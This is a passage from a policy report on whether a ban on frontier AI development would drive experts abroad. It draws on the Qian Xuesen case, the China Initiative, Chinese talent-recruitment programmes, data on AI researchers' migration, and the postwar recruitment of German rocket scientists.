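The best-known example of a restriction that gave an expert to a rival is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer and professor at the California Institute of Technology. According to Fortune (2024), US officials took away his security clearance and put him under partial house arrest in 1950, on suspicions that nobody ever substantiated. The United States let him go in 1955 after negotiations with China, and he then helped start China's rocket and space programmes.

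Qian's is a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the United States created China's missile programme by mistreating the person best able to lead it. Qian both lost his clearance and spent five years under restriction. Losing his clearance ended his access to secret work, as a development ban would end experts' access to advanced AI research. The confinement was an attempt to control his movement, and it may have done more than the loss of clearance to make him rule out a future in the United States. China might also have persuaded him to return even if US officials had done nothing.

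Qian is also famous because his return to China was so successful. Most people who lost a clearance in those years are not in the history books, whether they stayed or left. A fair estimate of the risk would count all of them, then count how many went abroad and how many of those did important work there.

Qian's case shows that a government can restrict an expert on security grounds and end up strengthening the programme it feared, even if it first holds the expert for years. China lost five years of Qian's work to the delay. A similar delay might matter more in AI, where methods go out of date quickly, although a ban would slow the progress that makes them outdated.

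### Scientists of Chinese descent after 2018

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its academic cases concerned scientists who had failed to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that by 2022, when the government stopped using the name, it had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged about two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a year, but by then Chen's laboratory had closed and the research group had broken up.

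The China Initiative did not outlaw any field of research, but it made ordinary work feel dangerous to many more people than it investigated. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues recruited volunteers through Chinese-American professional associations, and they warn that this probably exaggerates the harm.

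Xie and colleagues also used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later published only from China. Across all fields, the yearly number rose from 370 in 2010 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They write that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018, but that very few have gone back compared with the number who stay.

Whether departures accelerated depends on how they would have grown without the Initiative. If they had kept rising by the same number each year as they did between 2010 and 2018, there would have been about 1,320 in 2021, some 170 fewer than the actual total. If they had kept growing by the same percentage each year, there would have been about 1,580, more than the actual total. So the Initiative may have caused a modest increase or none. In engineering and computer science, the group closest to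 AI, there were 298 departures in 2021, 57 more than the first projection and 20 more than the second, though the pandemic was also affecting travel and careers that year.

Such a count may also be too high in its last years. A scientist who spent a year in China and published from there in 2021 would look like an emigrant until they next published from the United States. China was also becoming more attractive throughout the period, as its research budgets rose and recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents programme paid scientists to return.

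*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses CVs that academics posted online to compare ethnically Chinese students and researchers with others before and after 2016. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. More of the American loss therefore came from people who never arrived than from people who left. Many of the students who did not come chose other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China.

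Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found a similar decline among scientists who had collaborated with China before the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating such links. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper said the investigations had harmed their research. Like the stem-cell biologists, many scientists seem to have stayed where they were and changed their work or done less of it.

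Many of the effects that Flynn and colleagues found began around 2016, two years before the Initiative. They also appeared among people whom investigators were unlikely to target, such as researchers with Chinese surnames and Western first names, and the fall in enrolment was larger in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that a sense of hostility changed behaviour more than formal policy did. If so, the Initiative is weak evidence of what happens when a state restricts work, but useful evidence of what happens when experts believe that a state regards them as suspects.

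Among AI researchers specifically, few left. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had moved to other countries. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 10 would have gone anyway, but it does set an upper limit on the effect of six tense years on this group. The Carnegie researchers also described those who returned as very influential, so the group may have lost more than a tenth of its value.

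### How a development ban would differ

An engineer who left Michigan for California didn't need a visa or a new language and could fly home for the weekend, so the same pressure would probably move fewer people across a national border. But the pressure in Michigan was mild. A non-compete expires after a year or two, and it never stops an engineer from staying in their present job. A development ban would end the job, close off similar jobs at every other employer in the coalition, and have no obvious expiry date. These differences work in opposite directions, so the doubling in Michigan can't be used to predict how many AI experts would leave.

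Bush's stem-cell policy withheld federal money but left the work legal, so scientists could adapt to it easily. Donors could pay for a laboratory at Harvard, but under a ban they could not legally pay for a prohibited training run. American biologists could publish with colleagues in permissive countries, while the do-not-assist duty in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid the equivalent in AI. Apart from moving, a law-abiding expert's main option would be to change topic. The modest response to the stem-cell policy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI experts would stay under a ban, because so many of the scientists who stayed could continue their work.

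More AI experts would probably accept a change of topic if the permitted work were close to what they did before. A biologist who moved from human embryos to mouse cells kept most of their skills and much of their reputation. Someone who had worked on training methods for general models could move to medical AI, which the draft treaty would allow, but might find it a poor substitute. Levine's results from states that banned embryo research are the closest comparison, but they cover only intentions.

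The China Initiative differs from a development ban in who felt the pressure and where they could go. Scientists who returned to China usually went to a country whose language they spoke, and often to family. Most restricted experts would have no such ties to a noncompliant state unless they came from there. If the coalition's investigators therefore treated everyone from that state as a likely defector, the people who could most easily leave would face the hostility that Flynn and colleagues describe as well as the loss of work.

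Experts would also have more warning of a development ban. Michigan's inventors had none, because even the legislature did not realize what it was doing. States would negotiate a development ban in public for months or years, which would give experts time to leave early, as Pedersen did in 2001.

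## How well states recruit foreign experts

Experts who want to continue prohibited work abroad need a job offer there. China has launched more than 200 programmes to recruit scientists from overseas, according to the Stanford SCCEI research brief *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, so its record is the best guide to what a determined state can achieve. However, most of the scientists it attracted were Chinese people returning home, and a noncompliant state might have far fewer citizens working in foreign laboratories.

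### What a talent programme offers

China started the Thousand Talents Plan, the largest of these programmes, in 2008. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists separate branches for long-term, short-term, young and foreign recruits. CSET also translated the official 2011 notice that governed the branch for non-Chinese experts, as *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project*.

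Under these rules, a Chinese university or company first found a candidate and reached an informal understanding with them. The employer then applied to a provincial or ministerial office, and national officials had a panel of experts review the case before approving it. The programme therefore subsidised jobs that employers already wanted to fill. A state with few capable AI employers would also have to create the jobs.

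China's central government paid each long-term recruit 1 million yuan, about $143,000 at the mid-2020 exchange rate. The employer added 3 to 5 million yuan for research, and recruits received favourable treatment on housing, tax, medical care and residence. Employers also had to find work for a foreign recruit's spouse or pay the equivalent of a local salary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. Recruits had to work in China for at least nine months a year for at least three consecutive years. The authorities could recover part of the money if a recruit broke the contract.

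Other programmes require less commitment. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment* describes efforts by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research institute, to recruit foreign scientists to work there at least part-time. A part-time post would appeal to a restricted expert with a family in a coalition state, since they would not have to emigrate or even resign.

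China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, while the United States was investigating scientists with Chinese links. Two years later it quietly revived the programme in a new form, according to a Reuters investigation, *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (The Financial Express, 2023). The main replacement, Qiming, recruits in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and does not publish recruits' names. Its signing bonuses were typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One headhunting firm promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. Thousands of people had applied, but Reuters could not establish how many China had recruited.

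American investigations thus made Chinese recruitment harder to see but did not end it. If a coalition prosecuted people for accepting foreign posts, noncompliant states would probably hide their offers too, and the coalition would lose the public lists researchers now use to count recruits.

Local governments offer smaller sums. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, gives selected young scientists 500,000 yuan and up to three years of housing subsidy if they commit to three years of full-time work, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guide for the 2025 Pudong 'Pearl Talent Plan' direct recognition channel* (2025). Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such recruitment, describes a planned successor to the Thousand Talents Plan in its blog post *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The new plan would be municipal instead of national and would cover AI.

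These payments are generous for a university but small for a leading AI company. Qiming's largest typical bonus is less than Anthropic spent on an average employee in seven months of 2026. No scheme on this scale could outbid a frontier company for its senior staff. Under a development ban it would not need to, because frontier companies could no longer make competing offers for the same work.

### Who accepted and who declined

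From 2011 to 2018, the youth branch of China's Thousand Talents Plan offered money and posts to 3,586 people, two thirds of whom were working in the United States, according to CSET's *The Youth Thousand Talent Plans and China’s Military*. That is about 450 offers a year across all of science and engineering. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that the branch was aimed at scientists under 40 and that very few non-Chinese researchers took part.

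*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing …?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) is the best study of the program's results. It covers the first four groups of recruits, from 2011 to 2013, and compares 399 scientists who returned to China with 73 who turned down the offer. The table uses figures from Stanford SCCEI to show the position of both groups before the returnees moved.

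| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank in output among early-career US scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The scientists who accepted China's offers were good. More than half had doctorates from programmes among the world's top 100, and their output was not far below that of the scientists who declined. The two groups differed much more in their jobs. Nearly everyone who declined already had a faculty post, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory with almost no research funding of their own, so China was offering them independence they lacked.

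This selection effect is reassuring for a coalition only while its experts have good jobs. Like the scientists who declined, a senior researcher at a frontier AI company now has interesting work and far more resources than most host states could provide. After a ban, the same researcher would be more like the scientists who accepted, and might find a foreign offer of a laboratory and freedom to direct their own work much more attractive. Permitted work could prevent this, but only if it offered similar seniority and independence.

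Shi and colleagues then matched each returnee with scientists who had a similar education and early record but had stayed in universities abroad. After moving, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than these peers, and the gain held in high-impact journals. They were also the last author, a position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers as their peers.

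Much of the gain came from funding and staff. When Shi and colleagues adjusted for funding and team size, the returnees' lead in last-authored papers fell from 2.4 times to 1.4 times. The effect was also stronger in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs expensive equipment and large teams. The remaining lead could reflect other advantages of working in China, or a difference in ambition that the matching didn't account for, since scientists who expected to do well leading their own groups had more reason to accept.

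A host would therefore have to give AI experts large resources to get a similar result, and for much AI research that means chips. The study is also weaker evidence about whether a recruit could build a working system that the host could not have built otherwise, because it measured papers, which depend partly on how many students a professor supervises.

None of this shows that the programme caused the returns. Many recruits were at the stage when young scientists look for their first permanent post, and some would have gone back to China without a subsidy. Others who wanted to return may have waited for the award. The number of recruits is therefore an upper limit on how many people returned because of the programme.

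### Where leading AI researchers work

Some of the most valuable returnees to Chinese AI started or joined companies. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin mentioned earlier. Of the ten who moved to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then created Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

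Sheehan and Zhuang think China has become more attractive to researchers because they can now do frontier work there, which was rarely possible five or ten years earlier. Chinese companies also compete for them directly. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. A strong industry may attract researchers who would not move for a government bonus.

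The broadest recent data come from Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. The paper uses a sample of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, and defines a researcher's origin as the country of their undergraduate degree.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
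| Share of all researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of all researchers who are of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |

China overtook the United States in these three years, but hardly by recruiting foreigners. If 57 percent of the researchers took their first degree in China and 69 percent of those work there now, this group makes up about 39 percent of the whole sample. All researchers working in China make up 41 percent, so roughly 19 of every 20 of them took their first degree there. The figures for 2022 give a similar result.

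About half of China's gain came from growth in Chinese graduates, and the other half from a larger share of them working in China. If the share working at home had stayed at 57 percent, Chinese graduates working in China would have risen from about 26 percent of the sample to 32 or 33 percent, rather than 39 percent. Ma and Yang attribute the larger share working at home to the strong Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules. China's exit rules of September 2026 came too late to affect it.

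Ma and Yang also report that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every US-origin researcher working in China, down from 46 in 2022. Many of the Chinese-origin researchers arrived years ago as students, so the ratio does not show how many people moved in either direction in 2025. Readers can easily mistake it for a count of moves, partly because the Carnegie page presents it under the heading of talent flows. The summary of *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, states that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, one researcher "made the opposite journey".

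The ratio also exaggerates the difference in willingness to move, because Chinese-origin researchers outnumber US-origin ones by more than four to one. Allowing for this, a Chinese-origin researcher was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-origin researcher was to work in China. The few US-origin researchers in China may include Chinese citizens who went to an American university at 18 and then returned home.

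These data cover people who publish at an academic conference. Frontier companies keep much of their work secret, so the sample probably misses many of the experts a ban would restrict most. The previous edition also used a much smaller random sample, so the size of the changes since 2022 is less certain than their direction.

Johnston and Zegart (2026), in a study for the Hoover Institution, examined the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. This shows that a country with good universities can staff much of a frontier project with people who never left. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70 percent ended up in China. This should not be read as a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, since everyone in the study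 had contributed to a Chinese company's papers.

### Where researchers say they would go

Surveys can cover people who have not yet moved. In autumn 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked authors from NeurIPS and another top conference which countries they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. They received 524 answers, a response rate of 17 percent (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021).

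Among respondents living elsewhere, 58 percent named the United States, 35 percent the United Kingdom, 28 percent Canada, 25 percent Switzerland and 16 percent France. Few named China, though 53 percent of those who had earned their first degree there did. Respondents chose from a list of ten countries or wrote in another, so the results probably understate interest in smaller destinations.

When asked what mattered in such a decision, 91 percent of respondents chose professional opportunities and environment, 79 percent lifestyle and culture, 66 percent political climate, and 60 percent personal relations. Only 47 percent chose easy immigration or incentives from the host, the factors a talent programme can most easily change.

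Good science alone does not seem to attract people either. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 poll of *Nature* readers in which more than 60 percent expected China to produce the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

The 2019 answers are now old, and respondents gave them when they could do advanced AI research almost anywhere. After a ban, some of them would have professional opportunities only in noncompliant states, so those who ranked work first might consider countries they would not have thought of in 2019. The other reasons people gave would still count against many of the likely hosts. But about two thirds of the researchers living in the United States were already open to moving somewhere, so those with few ties at home would not be hard to find.

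### When both large employers join the ban

The United States and China together employed 75 percent of the researchers in the Carnegie sample. If the two countries led the ban, as Scher and colleagues propose, a researcher who moved between them would stay inside the coalition. Most of the evidence on recruitment concerns such moves. A noncompliant state would have to attract people without universities and AI companies like China's, and usually without as many citizens abroad.

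If China and the NATO members signed, as in Finke's scenario, the ban would cover four of the five favourite destinations in the 2019 survey, leaving only Switzerland outside it. It would also cover several governments that have competed for AI researchers with research funds or easier visas, such as Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

Some capable countries would remain outside the ban unless they chose to join. Singapore's two main universities rose from 25th and 29th place in the Carnegie ranking of institutions in 2022 to 13th and 16th. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its researchers, a higher share than China does. Both countries could probably offer a foreign expert good colleagues and a comfortable life, but they have close economic ties with the United States and China, so they could lose a lot by refusing to join.

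India differs because of its diaspora. In the sample of NeurIPS authors that Sheehan and Zhuang describe, 11 percent of those working at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in India. If India refused to join the ban, it could appeal to these people as China appealed to its own scientists, through family and language as well as money. It has so far had little success keeping leading researchers or building institutions for them. No Indian institution appeared in the Carnegie ranking in 2022 or 2025.

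The Gulf states have money and are already recruiting. The United Arab Emirates ranked second for net migration of AI talent (arrivals minus departures), according to *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (Jassem, 2026). That rank could come mainly from engineers who install AI systems for banks and government offices, so it does not show that the country has attracted people who could lead a frontier project. *How much technical talent is there?* estimates that the Emirati company Presight has only a handful of machine-learning researchers.

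Even engineers who install such systems seem to be scarce. Dubai's crown prince announced in May 2026 that the emirate's private sector should adopt AI agents within two years. Al Jaafari (2026) replied in *The missing piece in Dubai's AI strategy is talent* that experienced engineers and AI architects are among the hardest people to hire in the region. Al Jaafari runs an AI company there and is not neutral, but the complaint suggests that high net migration has not met local demand.

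The Iran war has made the Gulf a riskier place to build data centres. Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still out of service in September 2026, months after wartime attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Foreign workers have nonetheless largely stayed, AFP reported in Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026). But that report covers foreign workers of every kind, many of whom may have had nowhere better to go, while AI experts deciding whether to come would usually have other choices.

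Gulf companies can also get expertise through partnerships, supplying money or computers while the researchers stay where they are. Saudi Arabia's Humain agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for the next models of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Abu Dhabi's G42 has signed preliminary agreements with AMI Labs, the company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026).

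A do-not-assist duty would bar companies in the coalition from such partnerships wherever they involved prohibited work. Gulf states outside the ban would then have to hire researchers directly, when many researchers had just lost their jobs.

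## What states gained from German weapons scientists after 1945

A state that recruits foreign experts gains from them only if they can do useful work there. Germany after the Second World War is a good case to study because the victors banned weapons research there and then hired or seized many of the people who had done it. Specialists who knew the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, went to the United States and the Soviet Union, and others later took its designs to Egypt. The V-2's engine produced up to 27 tonnes of thrust, at a time when no Allied engine had produced more than 1.5. Comparing the three hosts gives some idea of how much different countries gain from similar expertise.

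### The Allied research ban

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly governed occupied Germany through the Allied Control Council. On 29 April 1946 the Council passed Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which prohibited all research of a mainly military kind. It also prohibited applied research in several fields with civilian uses, including nuclear physics, aerodynamics, jet propulsion and shipbuilding. Applied research on a second list of subjects required written permission from the commander of the occupation zone. Non-military basic research stayed legal unless it needed equipment so large or unusual that weapons researchers would also have found it valuable.

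Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty similarly prohibits some research, controls other research and limits equipment. The Allied Control Council also made laboratories register their staff and report every four months on each problem they studied, who was in charge of it and who funded it. Courts could imprison violators and, in serious cases, sentence them to death. Past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss or punish anyone, so a rocket engineer could have a career in Germany, though not in rocketry. Laboratories in the American zone filed reports under the law from 1946 to 1948, according to the CIA's *Research Establishments*, so the Americans at least administered it.

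The Soviet Union was much laxer. By October 1946 between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans were working for the Zentralwerke, a Soviet-run organisation in central Germany that was rebuilding the V-2. The Soviet Union was the equivalent of a state that had joined a development ban and was breaking it. The Western powers also employed Germans to do work that was illegal in Germany, but mostly in their own countries.

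American recruiters had brought a group of rocket engineers to Boston seven months before the law passed, so it could not have caused the first departures. Germany's defeat had already closed the laboratories, and the law then made it harder for specialists to resume their old work at home.

### The United States

The United States began recruiting German specialists in July 1945, at first to help in the war against Japan. The programme soon became known as Operation Paperclip, after the clips on the files of chosen candidates. According to most accounts, it brought more than 1,600 people to the country by 1959, but this figure may be too high. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, gives 642 arrivals by the end of 1952 and cites the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of a total of about 900 from Germany and Austria. The US National Archives hold about 1,700 case files, but some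 are for people who never came. In a sample of 225 files, only 128 belonged to people who had immigrated, which would suggest a total of about 970.

The best-known recruits were the rocket engineers under Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development. In August 1945 the US Army offered them one-year contracts, and 127 accepted. American troops had also taken about 100 finished V-2s and many tonnes of documents, so it is hard to tell how much the engineers taught the Army that it could not have learned from the rockets and papers alone.

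For several years the Army made little use of the team. According to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*, German rocket researchers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions in 1946 than those in America, because the United States had no programme yet to develop new rockets. Von Braun worked to keep the group together until there was one. In 1950 the Army moved the team, by then more than 130 Germans, to Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. There they developed the Redstone and Jupiter missiles, and later, at NASA, the Saturn rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. American companies manufactured these rockets. Of the other countries that hosted German engineers, only the Soviet Union could match America's budgets and factories.

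The United States gained in less famous fields too. Hagmann describes at least 50 specialists who worked at the Army's electronics laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. One of them, the Czech physicist Kurt Lehovec, later moved to industry and in 1959 patented a way to electrically isolate components on a single piece of semiconductor, an important step towards integrated circuits. Many American physicists had left government laboratories for universities after the war, and there were too few graduates to replace them, so part of the gain was simply extra staff.

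The United States had the largest research system in the world, but it still had trouble placing some recruits. Editha Karl-Kroupa, an internationally known expert on the chemistry of radium, arrived in June 1953, but most government laboratories had no interest in her work or expected delays with her security clearance. Officials wrote to more than 20 large companies, and she started at the chemical company Monsanto the following January.

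Historians disagree about how much the effort was worth. Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* credits the transfer of people and documents with helping American engineers use German methods they lacked, especially in aerospace and chemicals. But The National Interest's *Did Nazi Germany's Technology Turn America Into a Military Superpower?*, a review of a book by the historian Douglas O'Reagan, reports that the Americans were disappointed with what they found.

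### The Soviet Union

Soviet engineers had been building rockets since the 1920s and had tested more than 100 experimental engines. Stalin's purges then sent many leading designers, including Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, to prison camps. By 1945 the Soviet Union had factories, designers it had released, and a government willing to spend heavily on missiles, but it had no rocket comparable to the V-2.

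In July 1945 the Soviet engineer Boris Chertok set up Institute Rabe in Bleicherode, initially with 12 Germans, to reconstruct the V-2's flight controls. The Americans had most of the senior people, but in August Chertok persuaded Helmut Gröttrup, the former deputy for missile control, to come over from the American zone with his family. Gröttrup got his own bureau, and Mick writes that in 1946 he had more influence over his work than von Braun had over his. Independence was probably part of the attraction, as it was for the young Chinese scientists who accepted posts at home.

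Most of the Germans at these institutes had agreed to work for the Soviet Union in Germany, and few wanted to leave. Early on 22 October 1946, in what became known as Operation Osoaviakhim, Soviet soldiers woke specialists across the zone and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. The foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by the rocket engineer Albring, puts the number of trains at 92. A common count of the people taken is 2,552 specialists and 4,008 relatives, while Mick, who worked in Soviet archives, gives some 2,300 experts for that night and about 3,000 for the years 1945 to 1947. Only 302 of the specialists knew rocketry. The largest group worked on aircraft and jet engines.

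The rocket specialists were most useful in the first two years. The first two V-2s the Soviet Union launched, in October 1947, flew about 200 kilometres but missed their targets by 30 and 180 kilometres. Two Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, helped solve the problem, and each of the 13 Germans at the site received a bonus of 15,000 rubles, which was five months' pay for the Soviet engineer Boris Chertok. German staff also helped the Soviet engine designer Valentin Glushko copy the V-2's engine and then make it more powerful.

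In September 1948 the Soviet Union began testing the R-1, a copy of the V-2 made with Soviet materials, without any Germans present. By then Soviet managers had moved most of the German missile group to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, and had excluded them from Soviet projects for security reasons. Gröttrup's team proposed several new missiles, including one that the American historian Walter McDougall called the most advanced rocket design of its time, but the Soviet Union built none of them. By 1951 most of the Germans on the island spent their days gardening, reading or playing sport.

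Rivalry also limited the Germans' influence. Korolev wanted to build his own rockets, and Chertok recalled in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* that he saw the Germans as potential competitors. A host country with strong experts of its own can absorb foreign knowledge quickly, but those experts may then want to sideline the foreigners.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much time the Germans saved. Chertok later claimed that they had little influence on Soviet rocketry, while some German historians see their ideas in later Soviet missiles. National pride could affect either account. The historian Asif Siddiqi takes a middle position, arguing that the Germans were an essential catalyst in 1945 and 1946. His view fits the record best, because the Germans helped the Soviet Union master an existing weapon but had little part in designing new ones.

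Forcing the experts to move also made them less productive. According to Mick, many hoped at first that good work would get them sent home, but when they finished a project, they were given another. Some who volunteered to work on an anti-aircraft missile went home years later than colleagues who had refused. From 1949 many leading specialists did only what their contracts required and stopped offering ideas. Managers could not tell whether a scientist who produced nothing new was unwilling or unable. Mick concludes that high salaries and privileges did more for creativity than threats, though the Germans were already well paid. A graduate engineer among them earned about 4,000 rubles a month, a third more than Chertok, who supervised some of them. They wanted most of all to go home, and extra pay could not make up for having to stay.

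### Egypt

By the 1950s, German teams were also trying to build military jets in Spain, Argentina, Egypt and India, according to Logan's summary of Neufeld's research. Egypt had the most ambitious plans for missiles. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, first tried to buy them from the Soviet Union, which refused. Egypt then hired West German specialists from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, among them Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic* reports that the group felt underused in Germany, approached Egypt on its own initiative in 1959, and recruited about 35 other experienced Germans.

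According to NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*, the German scientists who went to Egypt brought designs based on two German wartime missiles, including the V-2, and on a French rocket. Egypt had what NTI calls a "primitive technical infrastructure", so it set up front companies in Europe to buy materials and hire more people. By the end of 1961 the Germans had a rocket plant, Factory 333, and in July 1962 Egypt launched four rockets of two types. It planned to make 900 missiles by 1970.

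None of the missiles entered service. NTI attributes this to guidance problems that the programme never solved. The US State Department's *Israel-UAR Missile Development* (1966) listed structural faults, other design problems and fast-rising costs as well. The American government wanted to persuade Israel to give up its own missiles, so it had a reason to make Egypt's look harmless. Israeli officials believed that Egypt needed only gyroscopes to activate 50 to 60 missiles. Later events favour the American view, since Egypt cancelled the programme's funding in 1967. It finally got guided missiles in 1973, when the Soviet Union supplied them complete.

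### What brought the Germans home from Egypt

Israel saw the German scientists as a serious threat, and in 1962 and 1963 its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, attacked and intimidated them. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* describes an ambush of one scientist in February 1963 and, two months later, threats by two agents to kill Goercke and his daughter. Swiss police arrested the agents, and the scandal damaged Israel's relations with West Germany. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, then halted the operation.

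West Germany did not order its citizens home. Heinrich von Brentano, a former foreign minister, said the government had no legal basis to stop any German from working abroad, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report *Germany Cannot Prevent Scientists from Working for Nasser, Leader Says*. Some officials may not have wanted to stop them. JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program* reports that Heinrich Gronau, an engineer who had run a jet fighter project near Cairo, claimed after returning that the government had known of the aircraft work and encouraged it. Riegler's *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen* (2016) describes West German policy as passive and reserved.

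Stars and Stripes (1964) reported in October that West Germany and other Western countries were quietly offering the German scientists in Egypt better-paid jobs elsewhere. Reports from Cairo over the next year conflicted. According to JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*, two of about ten rocket scientists had left and 120 aircraft workers had given notice. But JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reported that Germans still in Cairo denied that higher salaries had lured anyone away and claimed that two people were applying for every vacancy. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* then reported that more than 120 new Germans had arrived, more than had left.

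These reports are easier to reconcile if the senior scientists are considered separately from the other staff. Egypt could replace technicians and aircraft workers, so its total German staff stayed at around 500 or even grew, but it could not easily replace the few people who ran the missile programme. Pilz, the last of them, refused to renew his contract and left in secret, and JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* reported that no German then held a senior post in the programme. A coalition that counted only the total number of experts abroad could miss the departure or arrival of a few senior ones.

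The timing suggests that job offers and money mattered more than threats. The violence was at its worst in 1962 and 1963, but most of the Germans were still in Egypt at the end of 1964. At least 80 went home within five months in 1965. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* attributed their departure to inducements from the German government and industry, Egypt's shortage of hard currency to pay salaries, and a quarrel between the two governments over West Germany's recognition of Israel. Because these factors overlapped, nobody can say how many would have left for the job offers alone.

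Fear may still have made the offers more attractive. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes that nearly all the scientists accepted posts in Germany, "perhaps in fear for their lives". But fear could also discourage scientists from returning. Before he left, Pilz told an interviewer that he had no plans to return because the West German authorities had not guaranteed his safety (JTA, *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*). In *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, a study of Israel's public campaign against the scientists, Riemer and Podeh (2026) conclude that such campaigns can achieve less than intended or backfire.

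### Why the gains differed

The host states gained roughly in proportion to the industry and engineers they already had. The United States and the Soviet Union could make precise parts and test many rockets, and had engineers who could learn from the Germans. Egypt depended on the Germans for nearly everything. According to a review in Middle East Quarterly, Owen Sirrs's book on the Egyptian programme judges the Germans to have been its "center of gravity" and its most vulnerable point. When the senior Germans left, few Egyptians could take over. AI experts would depend on advanced chips much as the rocket engineers depended on factories.

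Three countries are too few to prove the point, and Egypt differed in other ways. It had a few dozen experienced rocket specialists, compared with about 130 in von Braun's team and 302 in the Soviet Union. The specialists in Egypt had only about four years and worked under threat of attack. But the guidance problems appeared while the Germans were still in charge, so their departure cannot be the main reason. India did better with aircraft. A joint German and Indian team developed a jet fighter, the HF-24 Marut, that the Indian air force flew. A poorer host can therefore benefit from foreign experts, at least when its own engineers work beside them.

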